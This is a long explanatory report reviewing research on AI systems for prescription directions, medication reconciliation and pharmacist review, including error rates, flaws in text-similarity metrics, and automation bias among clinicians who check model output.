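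T5 made about 58 errors for every 100 by MEDIC on the prescriptions that MEDIC handled, and about 93 for every 100 on the much smaller group where MEDIC stopped. T5 was therefore more accurate at writing directions, while MEDIC was better at flagging prescriptions for which it should not write them. Using MEDIC's checks to choose the prescriptions and T5 to write the directions would have produced fewer errors than either system alone, at least in this sample.

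The comparison also leaves out any errors technicians may make after MEDIC stops, when they have to type a difficult direction without help.

MEDIC's lead over Claude is harder to explain this way, because Claude still made over four times as many severe errors as MEDIC on the prescriptions that MEDIC handled. T5 and MEDIC both made very few severe errors, and the difference between them was not significant.

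The undisclosed counts can be roughly estimated from the widths of the intervals. If the systems mostly made errors on different prescriptions, MEDIC would have had about 35 to 40 near misses and Claude about 160. Perhaps four of MEDIC's and about 20 of Claude's were severe, and the intervals for severe errors are so wide because these counts are small.

### What the general models got wrong

Claude gave wrong doses, frequencies and routes, and left out timing instructions. In the most alarming case, it added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could kill a patient who also takes long-acting insulin at that time.

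Pais and colleagues also tried ChatGPT4 and Gemini Pro in December 2023, on a few invented prescriptions modelled on real ones. Many of the errors came from filling in missing details, such as assuming that a drug was a tablet or capsule, adding "by mouth" or making up a dose. T5 made the same kind of error and once wrote a direction unrelated to the prescription.

The prompt made such guesses likely. The model had to give the most standard and accurate direction "with no more information available" and print nothing else. The prompt didn't include the drug's name or any way to report that the dose was missing. MEDIC had the drug's catalogue entry and could stop instead of guessing.

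When the team added the catalogue information to the prompt for the invented prescriptions, all the general models did better, though they still failed on a complex case. The team used this fuller prompt only as a supplementary check, so the ratio of 4.38 compares Claude with a system that had information about the drug and could decline to answer. Claude had neither advantage, and even an experienced pharmacist would make mistakes under those conditions.

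### How text-similarity scores hid harmful errors

Pais and colleagues also scored the systems with BLEU and METEOR, two measures from machine translation. BLEU compares an output with a reference text. It calculates the share of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also appear in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. (It also penalises outputs that are too short.)

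Suppose the reference is "take 20 mg by mouth once weekly" and the output says "daily" instead of "weekly", an error that could be fatal. The output still matches six of seven words, five of six word pairs, four of five three-word runs and three of four four-word runs, which gives it a BLEU score of 0.81. Pais and colleagues note that a score above 0.7 is close to human performance on some translation tasks.

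*PharmMT* (Li, Lester and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem with an earlier system for writing directions. The reference direction was "take 1 tablet by mouth every morning and every evening." One output replaced "and" with "&", and another told the patient to take 10 tablets each time. The table shows how BLEU gives both outputs the same score when the full stop is counted as a word.

| | "&" instead of "and" | "10 tablets" instead of "1 tablet" |
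|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Two-word runs matched | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Three-word runs matched | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Four-word runs matched | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| METEOR | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The ampersand is in the middle of the sentence, so it breaks more four-word runs than the tenfold overdose near the start. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word, such as "tablets" for "tablet", as matches, and it scores the overdose higher than the harmless ampersand.

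On the 1,200 prescriptions, T5 scored slightly higher than MEDIC on both measures, and Claude scored well below them. In Stanford University's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025), Mohsen Bayati, one of MEDIC's developers, calls these scores "not the right metric" and argues for comparing how safe the outputs are for patients.

That is right, although the scores had some use. They ranked Claude last and favoured T5, which did make fewer errors on the prescriptions that MEDIC handled. But they didn't measure how dangerous an error was, and they can't give a system credit for stopping when it should.

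A safety check can lower a system's scores. PharmMT compares the numbers in its output with those in the prescriber's text and restores the prescriber's wording if they disagree. Adding this check cut its METEOR score from 82.9 to 79.6 out of 100. Pharmacist trainees who reviewed 300 of the finished directions still found fundamental errors in 17 of them (5.7%), mostly in complex directions such as "every day except Sundays".

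### Near misses in live use

Amazon Pharmacy then used MEDIC in place of its existing system, which combined rules with machine learning. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% interval 26% to 40%). Technicians accepted 28.5% more of the suggestions and edited 44.3% fewer of those they accepted.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in staff, prescriptions or checking could have contributed to the result. The team also kept updating MEDIC during the test, using suggestions that technicians had rejected or heavily edited. MEDIC probably improved on the older system, but the result is not evidence of how a general-purpose model would have done in live use.

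Near misses are also an imperfect measure of safety, because they count only the errors that pharmacists catch. Suppose technicians make 100 errors and pharmacists catch 90. If pharmacists become less careful and catch only 60 of the 100, near misses fall by a third, but errors reaching patients rise from 10 to 40.

Fewer edits at Amazon Pharmacy could mean either that the suggestions were better or that technicians were less careful. There is no evidence that technicians were less careful, but the study did not measure harm to patients. In *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026) warn that pharmacists may come to approve AI output without much thought. They reviewed 272 papers and reports on AI in pharmacy practice. All mentioned a risk to patients, but only 7% had risk as a main focus.

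MEDIC's test also covered only electronic prescriptions with a single dose and frequency. These make up over 98% of the pharmacy's directions, but the rest, such as those for a steroid dose that is lowered every few days, are more prone to error. In *Using AI to improve medication safety*, a commentary on the study, Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024) argue that reducing medication errors for patients will take more than translating prescriptions into plain English.

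### Specialisation, rules or guardrails

MEDIC differed from Claude in its training, its rules, its access to the catalogue and its ability to stop. Because all four changed at once, the study can't show how much each contributed. The most useful missing test would give a general model the catalogue entry in its prompt and apply MEDIC's five checks to its output.

Other studies suggest that the ability to withhold an answer matters a great deal. In *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures*, Haaker, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with RxSig, a set of rules written by one of the team, on directions for heart-failure drugs. RxSig gives no answer if the text contains a number its rules don't account for.

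| | Correct daily doses | Wrong daily doses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7,051 | 179 |
| RxSig | 6,845 | 71 |

GPT-4o produced 206 more correct doses than RxSig, but also 108 more wrong ones. For example, it read "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day" as 25 mg a day, halving the 50 mg even though that was already the dose in half a tablet. Haaker and colleagues favour RxSig, because a clinician can look up a missing dose but may act on a wrong one.

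Combining the two kinds of system may work even better. In *Structuration Automatique de la Posologie en Français*, Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues (2025) tested systems on 129 French dosage sentences, counting a sentence as correct only if every field was right. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 73% with a carefully written prompt and 84% after fine-tuning. Their company's existing system, a small trained model with rules, scored 85%.

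When they sent the existing system's low-confidence sentences to Gemini and kept whichever answer had the higher confidence score, accuracy rose to 91%. The test was small, so this meant only about eight more sentences correct, and Gemini had learned from the existing system's output. The two systems' errors still differed in useful ways. Gemini read two capsules "morning and evening" as two capsules once a day, while the existing system missed phrases meaning "if needed".

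General models can also beat specialised ones at this kind of work. In *Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task*, Garcia-Agundez, Kay and colleagues (2024) asked models to calculate an average daily dose from directions that often gave different doses on different days. With 100 examples in its prompt, GPT-4 got 94% of hydroxychloroquine doses almost exactly right, while ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned on about 530 directions, got none.

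The comparison was closer for prednisone, where there was far more training data. GPT-4 was almost exactly right for 93% of directions and ClinicalBERT for 0.5%, but with a tolerance of 10% of the average dose, ClinicalBERT was slightly ahead (96.3% against 94.8%). ClinicalBERT had learned to estimate the dose but not to calculate it exactly. MEDIC avoids this weakness because its small model only labels words and code does the rest.

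These results make it likely that much of MEDIC's advantage came from its rules, catalogue and checks. A hospital or pharmacy could use the same safeguards with a general model.

### Later versions and newer models

Amazon owns MEDIC, employed most of the team and supplied the data, which it has not made public. No outside group seems to have replicated the study, and doing so would be difficult without similar pharmacy records.

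Amazon Pharmacy has since adopted general-purpose models. In AWS's *Amazon Pharmacy Improved Prescription Processing Time by 90% with Gen AI*, Amazon engineer Alexandre Alves describes moving from custom models to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running large generative models. Alves reports a 90% improvement in processing time but gives no error rates. Amazon says a pharmacist still reviews every prescription.

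Tests of newer models on this task are scarce. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, published in May 2026, still used ChatGPT-4.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. In the study, 62 health professionals rated instructions that the models wrote to accompany prescriptions. ChatGPT had a median score of 88.4 and Llama 66.5. Llama's median was 79.9 when it was given the drugs' patient leaflets, but that gain could be due to chance.

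Claude 2.1 was three years old by late 2026, and current models would very likely make fewer of its errors. It is less certain whether they would stop when a prescriber leaves out the dose, and a fair test would have to allow them to stop.

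## Building and comparing medication lists at admission and discharge

MEDIC works on one prescription at a time, but hospital staff admitting a patient need a correct list of everything the patient takes, and they often have to build it in a hurry. *REAMINAS*, a study of medication lists from an emergency department, cites evidence that up to 64% of prescribing errors in hospitals occur at admission. Patients may be too ill to name their medicines, their records may be missing, and their family doctors are hard to reach at night and on weekends.

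### The four steps of reconciliation

Suppose the patient from the first example, who takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation and stopped aspirin in March, arrives with severe abdominal pain. Medication reconciliation then has four steps:

1. Gather the medicines recorded in each available source.
2. Establish the "best possible medication history", a single list of what the patient actually takes.
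3. Compare that list with the hospital's orders.
4. Resolve each difference, by deciding whether it is deliberate and correcting it if it is not.

| Medicine | Clinic note | Pharmacy record | Patient's account | Admission orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban | 5 mg twice daily | 5 mg twice daily | takes it once a day | none |
| Aspirin | stopped in March | last collected in February | stopped | 81 mg daily |
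| Metformin | 500 mg twice daily | 1,000 mg twice daily | 1,000 mg twice daily | 1,000 mg twice daily |
| Ibuprofen | – | – | buys it for back pain | none |

Gathering the medication list consists of extracting and normalising entries. The second step already needs some judgement. A rule that uses the newest record would probably give the correct entry for metformin, but finding out that the patient takes half the prescribed apixaban requires a conversation.

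Comparing the lists is mostly mechanical if the drug names have standard codes and the software has correctly separated current medicines from stopped ones. The comparison would flag apixaban and ibuprofen as missing from the orders and aspirin as an addition.

Resolving those differences takes clinical judgement. The doctor may have withheld apixaban because the patient might need surgery, or may have forgotten it. Leaving out ibuprofen is probably right, because taking it with apixaban raises the risk of bleeding, but someone should also tell the patient. The aspirin order looks like a mistake copied from an old list.

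Staff repeat the comparison at discharge, adding the ward's medicines and the discharge prescriptions, partly to catch any paused drug that nobody has restarted.

### What researchers had automated by 2024

*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026), a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, found 94 studies up to June 2024 that used machine learning for some part of medication reconciliation.

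| Part of reconciliation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Building the medication history | 94 |
| Comparing lists to find differences | 2 |
| Resolving the differences | 0 |

The review left out tools that use only rules, so the second row understates what hospitals can buy. An earlier review it cites found that about half of electronic reconciliation tools detected differences automatically. The zero for resolving differences is more informative. To learn that step, a model would need examples labelled with the reason for each difference, and doctors rarely write the reason down.

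Few of the text-based systems for medication histories could have produced a list of current medicines on their own. Of the 72 studies that used text, 57 extracted details such as doses, 28 linked those details to drugs, and only nine looked for changes such as a stopped drug.

Only one of the 94 studies went beyond developing a model. It appears to be *An Observational Study to Evaluate the Usability and Intent to Adopt* (2016), which tested a tablet app for clinics. The app's model split prescription directions into fields with an error rate below 2%, and the patient and clinician then reviewed the medication list together. The study concludes that because both check the output, the AI "will not endanger patient safety", but this depends on them noticing its mistakes.

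Better software for reconciling medication lists may not be enough to help patients, because the evidence that reconciliation itself improves outcomes is very uncertain, according to a Cochrane review cited in *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*.

There is also some direct evidence that general models are weaker at judgement than at organising lists. In *Conducting medication reviews* (2026), ChatGPT's recommendations for older patients agreed poorly with those of health professionals, although it found some useful changes that they had missed. The study suggests using it to structure diagnoses and medication lists instead. (A medication review asks whether each drug is still appropriate, which is a broader question than whether two lists agree.)

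The 94 studies don't include commercial systems that nobody has evaluated in research. Healthcare IT News' *AI improves medication management and aids caregivers at Emory Healthcare* describes one such system, which converts free-text pharmacy directions into fields in the hospital's records and interprets missing details. MEDIC would stop at such gaps, and a system that fills them needs a very good source for its answers. DIHI, a health innovation institute at Duke University, describes a tool that would gather records and flag discrepancies before a clinician interviews the patient. In one Duke programme, 80% of patients had no medication review at discharge.

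### AMREC and its 98.3% accuracy

*A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review* (2025) describes AMREC, which uses a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to extract 18 elements from each prescription. A voice agent then goes through the list with the patient, corrects any differences and asks about other medicines. Unlike almost all of the 94 earlier systems, AMREC compares the record with the patient's account.

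The abstract reports that the extraction model had "an accuracy rate of 98.3% across prescription elements". The most natural reading is that 98.3% of individual elements were correct, but the wording is ambiguous. The share of prescriptions with an error depends on how accuracy was defined and how the errors were spread across prescriptions.

| Assumption | Prescriptions with at least one error |
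|---|---|
| 98.3% of elements are right, and errors are independent | 27% |
| 98.3% of elements are right, and each error is in a different prescription | 31% |
| 98.3% of elements are right, and each faulty prescription has all 18 wrong | 1.7% |
| 98.3% of prescriptions have every element right | 1.7% |

The first figure is 0.983^18, or about 0.73. Under the same assumption, the list for a patient with ten prescriptions would be fully correct less than 5% of the time.

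The true figure is probably below 27%, because errors tend to cluster. A score for whole prescriptions, like the one Fei and colleagues used, would remove the doubt.

Patients could correct some extraction errors during the conversation, before the list reaches a clinician. A patient who takes a tablet once a day might well object to "twice daily", but fewer patients would notice a wrong strength. User testing showed that the agent could confirm, correct, remove and add medicines, but this doesn't mean it does so reliably.

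### How the layout of a record affects the list

Developers who give a model structured records have to decide how to lay them out in the prompt. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* compared four layouts using 200 synthetic patients, who had between 1 and 16 current medicines:

- Raw JSON, the nested format in which the records arrive.
- A table with one row per prescription, oldest first.
- A narrative with one sentence per medicine, in which current medicines come first under their own heading.
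- A timeline with one line per prescription, oldest first, mixing current and past medicines.

Five open models had to list each patient's current medicines. The table shows average F1, where only exact matches to the names in the record count as correct.

| Model | JSON | Table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.859 |
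| BioMistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

Switching from JSON to the narrative raised Mistral's score by 19 points with no further training. But the code that wrote the narrative had already separated current medicines from past ones, so Mistral only had to copy the names under the first heading.

Every prescription in the task had a status field, and the answer key was the list of medicines marked "active", so a few lines of ordinary code would have scored 1.00 without a language model. The experiment shows how well models copy out a complete list, which is useful to know, but it doesn't test whether they can reconcile conflicting sources.

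The smaller models often failed to finish long lists. Mistral's recall fell from 0.96 for patients with one current medicine to 0.24 for those with 11. Llama 8B's recall fell to about 0.80 for patients with ten or more, while Llama 70B's stayed close to perfect. The number of years of past prescriptions made no difference. With the JSON layout, Mistral omitted 25 mg hydrochlorothiazide tablets, a common treatment for high blood pressure, for 34 of the 53 patients who took them.

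The paper recommends JSON for the 70B model, but JSON's lead over the narrative was not statistically significant. With the narrative, the model produced a perfect list for 197 patients, one more than with JSON, and its other three replies scored zero because the scoring software couldn't read their format.

The 70B model's low timeline score may also come largely from formatting. The paper attributes it to difficulty in reasoning about time, but 174 patients had perfect scores, 25 scored zero, and almost none fell in between. Most of the entries marked false were correct drugs with an RxNorm code added to the name, which exact matching rejects.

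The models omitted more drugs than they invented. With JSON, for example, Mistral had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.67.

The precision averages also make invented drugs look more common than they were, because an unreadable reply counted as zero. Phi's average precision with JSON was 0.73, but 33 of its 200 replies were unreadable, and its average for the rest was about 0.87. A person checking these lists should therefore spend most of their time looking for missing drugs.

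BioMistral, a version of Mistral with further training on biomedical articles, returned garbled text or repeated its instructions. It seems to have lost the ability to follow instructions during that training. The experiment included no medical model properly trained to follow instructions, so it provides little evidence about medical tuning in general.

All these scores are probably higher than a hospital would get from the same models, because synthetic records have consistent drug names and reliable status fields. In real records, a prescription can stay marked as active long after the patient has stopped taking the drug.

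### MIRA and the physicians

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested a general model on building the medication list through conversation. Their agent, MIRA, used GPT-4o, with OpenAI's o1-preview for planning. It handled 574 simulated emergency cases based on real MIMIC-IV records. In each case, it questioned a simulated patient (another language model), ordered tests, chose treatments and entered the patient's home medicines in the record.

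Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of the same cases on screen. One group had four board-certified specialists, and the other had two specialists and four residents.

| Home medicines | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.2% | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| Precision | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Duplicate treatments, all medicines | 4.6% | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The physicians' recall is low even though an entry such as "continue home medications" earned full credit for the drug names. According to the supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, this low recall does not prove that the AI is clinically better. Emergency doctors deal with urgent problems first and often leave the full list to nurses or pharmacists. The supplement cites one study in which a complete history took a median of 24 minutes, and another in which emergency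 physicians spent a median of 2.2 minutes per hour on reconciliation.

Physicians do much better on real wards. *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation* reports that they recorded 189 medicines for 65 patients, while pharmacists recorded 334. In a larger study that it cites, physicians recorded 2,548 and pharmacists 3,085. Physicians listed 57% and 83% as many medicines as pharmacists, compared with 12.5% and 18.1% in the simulation. Pharmacists would have been a better comparison for the simulation, which probably measured how much physicians were willing to type for an imaginary patient.

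MIRA's simulated patient was also unusually helpful, because it had the medication list that Ferber and colleagues used for scoring and could recite as many as 34 medicines. MIRA still had to ask the right questions and record the answers accurately, but it didn't have to deal with a patient who remembers only what a pill looks like.

The precision scoring was also generous. A physician reviewed any drug that was not on the reference list and did not count new hospital treatments or "as needed" medicines as errors. That is fair for drugs that MIRA listed to be started in hospital, but it could miss errors such as a made-up painkiller listed as a home medicine.

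MIRA matched the reference on 95.6% of doses, 92.8% of frequencies, 92.6% of timings and 96.4% of routes. It got all four right for 88.0% of prescriptions. If errors in the four details were independent, that figure would have been about 79%, so MIRA's errors tended to occur together in the same prescriptions. The same may be true of AMREC's errors.

Some of the mismatches arose because MIRA supplied a dose or frequency that the reference lacked. Ferber and colleagues point out that such values are not necessarily wrong, but in a home medication list they are still guesses.

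One of MIRA's published lists shows another way to lose information. The free-text instruction for one drug was "6 mg daily, 4 mg in the evening, and 4 mg at bedtime", a total of 14 mg, but the structured fields beside it contained only 6 mg once a day. Software that used those fields would order less than half the dose a pharmacist would see in the text.

The task also included deciding whether to continue or pause each home medicine, but the reconciliation scores cover only what MIRA wrote down. In a separate safety review of 56 patients, a physician found no severe drug interactions or allergy conflicts. The physician flagged a case in which MIRA correctly started the anticoagulants warfarin and enoxaparin together, but without specifying when to stop enoxaparin. If the ward team didn't notice, the patient could stay on both drugs too long and bleed.

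### Checking notes against hospital tables

A patient's notes and tables can disagree about more than a drug name. For example, a note might describe a dose increase after a poor response, while the tables show only one dose. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether general models could find such conflicts.

Annotators marked 8,042 items in 105 MIMIC-III notes, including drugs, test results and examination findings, and checked each against the hospital's tables. They judged 27% inconsistent with the tables. The share was 42% in discharge summaries and about 16% in physicians' and nurses' notes.

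The team then built EHR-Inspector, which uses a language model to split a note into topics, pick out the items, work out when each event happened and search the tables for evidence. These are its scores on discharge summaries, with any clinically reasonable match accepted.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 72% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56% | 65% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49% | 45% |
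| GPT-OSS 20B | 30% | 59% |

Recall here is the share of all marked items that the system both found and judged correctly, not the share of conflicts it detected. Gemini's recall on physicians' notes was 80%, but a program that found every item and always answered "consistent" would score 84%, because 84% of the items in those notes were consistent. The discharge summaries are better evidence that Gemini can detect conflicts, since the same program would score only 58% on them.

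Kwon and colleagues also tried specialised models for finding the items, with Gemini handling the remaining steps. Three biomedical BERT models trained on other datasets together gave an overall F1 of 68%, compared with 75% when Gemini handled every step. A MedGemma model fine-tuned on the benchmark's own notes raised precision to 79%, but recall fell to 53%.

Every model's most common error was answering before searching far enough. With medicines, a model could report a drug as missing from the tables when it was listed under another name. Staff would then have to investigate a conflict that didn't exist, like the false mismatches at Vanderbilt that Jiang and colleagues traced to drug names.

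Kwon and colleagues gave no separate score for medicines. EHR-Inspector also leaves out past events and future plans, because the tables mainly cover the current hospital stay. That is sensible for this benchmark, but reconciliation depends on some of this information, such as a drug stopped before admission or one due to start after discharge. The system would be more useful for checking whether a discharge summary correctly describes the drugs the patient received on the ward.

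## What clinicians catch when they check a model's output

The usual safeguard for all these systems is a clinician who checks the output before it enters the record. The protection this gives depends on which errors the clinician notices, and few studies have counted the errors clinicians miss.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to two groups. Doctors assembled discharge documents for one group from standard templates. For the other group, they edited drafts from an open model that ran on the hospital's own machines. The analysis covered 117 children, including 58 in the model group. Doctors changed 48 of those 58 drafts before signing.

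| Error in the drafts | Total | Fixed by doctors | Left in the signed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions that the record did not support | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong expansions of abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 16 |

Because there were so few errors, the true share that doctors catch could be anywhere from 61% to 93% for unsupported additions and from 13% to 48% for wrong expansions. The difference between the two is still too large to attribute to chance. Reviewers judged that none of the errors left in the final medical records was seriously consequential. Yesil gives no separate figures for medicines.

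Clinicians probably miss wrongly expanded abbreviations because the record seems to support them. If a model wrongly expands "MS" to "magnesium sulfate", a doctor who checks the record finds "MS" in the right place and may move on, whereas a search for an invented drug would find nothing.

### Why a missing drug is harder to notice than an invented one

Suppose a model turns a long record into a list of ten drugs, one of them invented. A reviewer who searches the record for each name will find only nine. If the model instead leaves out a drug, such as apixaban, every search succeeds and the list looks correct. To find the omission, the reviewer has to go through the record and note every drug, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

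*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations, gives the same explanation for why omissions are hard to find. It also cites evidence that human checking can work very well on other errors, having cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many speech-recognition errors presumably stand out because the misheard word makes no sense in its sentence.

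*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* compares invented details and omissions at a South Korean hospital. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors edited the draft with the invented detail, and all but the least experienced removed it.

The omissions were harder to interpret. When the same six doctors wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the same item 58% of the time. The paper's explanation is that the missing details were unimportant, which is plausible. But doctors and the model may instead miss the same important details, in which case a doctor would be a poor check on the model.

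Doctors who know the patient have a better chance of catching errors. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received daily drafts about their own patients from a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *MedAgentBrief*, they gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The figures can't include omissions the doctors missed. A pharmacist who first meets a patient at admission has much less knowledge of the patient to check a draft against.

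Stanford University (2026) describes a draft summary that did not mention that the patient had finished a nine-day course of antibiotics, or that the patient's antibiotic tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers judged that the summary posed no risk, but the same omission in a medication list could lead the next doctor to stop the tablets, assuming they were part of the finished course.

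Some invented details are easy to miss because they sound routine. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, checked 100 summaries by a 2023 version of GPT-4. They found hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%. Fifteen of the hallucinations filled in words that the hospital had blacked out for privacy, so the 42% is higher than it would be in normal use. In three cases GPT-4 invented a plan to continue medicines as prescribed, which could contradict a doctor who had told the patient to stop a drug.

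Williams and colleagues rated the potential for harm on a scale from 0 to 7, and the average error scored only 0.57. In one case, the model omitted a concern about a Tylenol (paracetamol) overdose, which can destroy the liver.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

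| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In an experiment using mammograms and a simulated system, experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half right after a wrong suggestion. Because of that setup, the percentages don't carry over to medication lists.

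The effect could still be strong in medication work, because errors there are rare. At the 97.2% accuracy that Schwethelm and colleagues found for discharge medicines, a reviewer would see about 35 correct entries for every wrong one. Each correct entry gives the reviewer a little more reason to skim the next, so a more accurate model may make the remaining errors harder to catch.

Explaining a model's output to clinicians does not reliably help them catch its errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce that loss.

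Reviewers can also trust a model too little. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes "algorithmic aversion", in which people stop trusting a system after seeing it make an error, even if it still does better than humans.

Readers may check polished writing less carefully even when they don't know a computer wrote it. In a study at NYU Langone Health, residents had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary of the hospital stay. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* reports that the residents did not know whether a doctor or a model had written each summary. They changed less of the model's text, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the model's summaries after editing, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The hospital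 attributes this to automation bias, but trust in computers can't be the cause if the residents didn't know a computer had written the text. The fluent text and the three-minute limit seem more likely causes.

### Pharmacists with Claude in Singapore

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested whether a model could help pharmacists find prescribing errors. They wrote 40 patient cases from 16 specialties and put 91 errors into them. An expert panel judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm. Six pharmacists reviewed cases with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024.

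| Share of errors found | Pharmacist alone | Claude alone | Pharmacist with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Errors that could cause serious harm | about 44% | 52% | 66% |
| Wrong dose, frequency or duration | 52% | – | 43% |

Pharmacists with Claude found roughly 19 of the 29 serious errors, 1.5 times as many as the 13 found by pharmacists alone. This is encouraging, but the overall difference between the three ways of working was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and pharmacists with Claude still missed about a third of the serious errors.

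The dosing result is more worrying for medication records. Pharmacists found fewer dosing errors with Claude than without it. Ong and colleagues suggest that Claude's broad training did not reflect current or local dosing guidelines. They also compare the pharmacists with radiologists who did worse after seeing inaccurate AI predictions. If the comparison holds, some pharmacists may have dropped a correct objection because Claude had not flagged the error, but the sample is too small to be sure.

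Giving Claude reference material to consult did not help either. Its accuracy was 49% with the material and 51% without.

### Pharmacists with a local model in Shanghai

In September 2026, Liu, Ding and colleagues reported much better results in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*. They ran Qwen3-14B, a fairly small general model, on a hospital's own server. For each drug, a conventional program looked up its code and added the relevant parts of the package insert to the prompt. This cut the share of prescriptions with a hallucination from 19.7% to 4.7%. The model then wrote alerts, each linked to the text of the insert.

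Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 real outpatient prescriptions. One reviewed each prescription unaided and the other reviewed it with the alerts, and they swapped roles halfway through. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate and 151 appropriate.

| Reviewer | Inappropriate prescriptions found (of 62) | False alarms (of 151) |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 | 9 |
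| Qwen alone | 62 | 15 |
| Pharmacist with Qwen | 61 | 5 |

The pharmacists must have rejected at least ten of Qwen's 15 false alarms, so they weren't simply accepting whatever it flagged. They also took 1.1 minutes per prescription instead of 2.3, not counting the time Qwen took to prepare its alerts.

Qwen missed nothing in this sample, so the study can't show whether the pharmacists would have caught its omissions. A pharmacist who read only the flagged prescriptions could have done as well as one who read them all. If a hospital adopted the system and its pharmacists learned to read only the flagged prescriptions, they would miss whatever Qwen missed.

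The range of errors was also narrow. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis. Eleven had a dosage problem, and none had a significant drug interaction.

Both studies test judgement about prescriptions more than the reading of records. The Shanghai prescriptions were already in structured fields and had a median of two drugs. In Singapore, staff had reconciled the medicines beforehand in 33 of the 40 cases. Neither study tested whether pharmacists notice when a model misses a drug in a ten-page note or lists a stopped anticoagulant as current.

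### A hospital summary tool and its 12% figure

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes how Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a summary tool built into the record system of a seven-hospital group. They collected 706 summaries and split them into individual facts. There were too many to check by hand, so they built an AI system to look for hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries.

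That is about seven flagged facts in a summary of 60. Yesil Science calls them fabricated, which goes further than the evidence. The researchers had validated the detector on only five summaries, where it disagreed with physicians on about 3% of facts. If it disagreed that often across all the summaries, the true rate could be from 9% to 15%. The account doesn't separate medicines from other facts or give the number of errors clinicians noticed.

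The clinicians' survey answers are arguably more worrying than the error rate. About 46% said they felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification, so nearly half might not check summaries that each contain several flagged facts. Yesil Science instead presents this figure as a sign of distrust.

The tool also used an average of only 5.8% of a patient's notes. Hospital notes repeat one another a lot, so the tool may have missed less than 94% of the information. But if the only mention of a stopped drug was in a note the tool hadn't used, a clinician who checked every sentence of the summary would find nothing wrong.

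### When the model's draft is better than the doctor's

A model that makes errors may still be safer than current practice, because clinicians make errors too. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* cites studies in which pharmacies dispensed the wrong drug, strength or form more than 1% of the time. Unaided pharmacists missed over half of the errors in Singapore and 45% of the inappropriate prescriptions in Shanghai.

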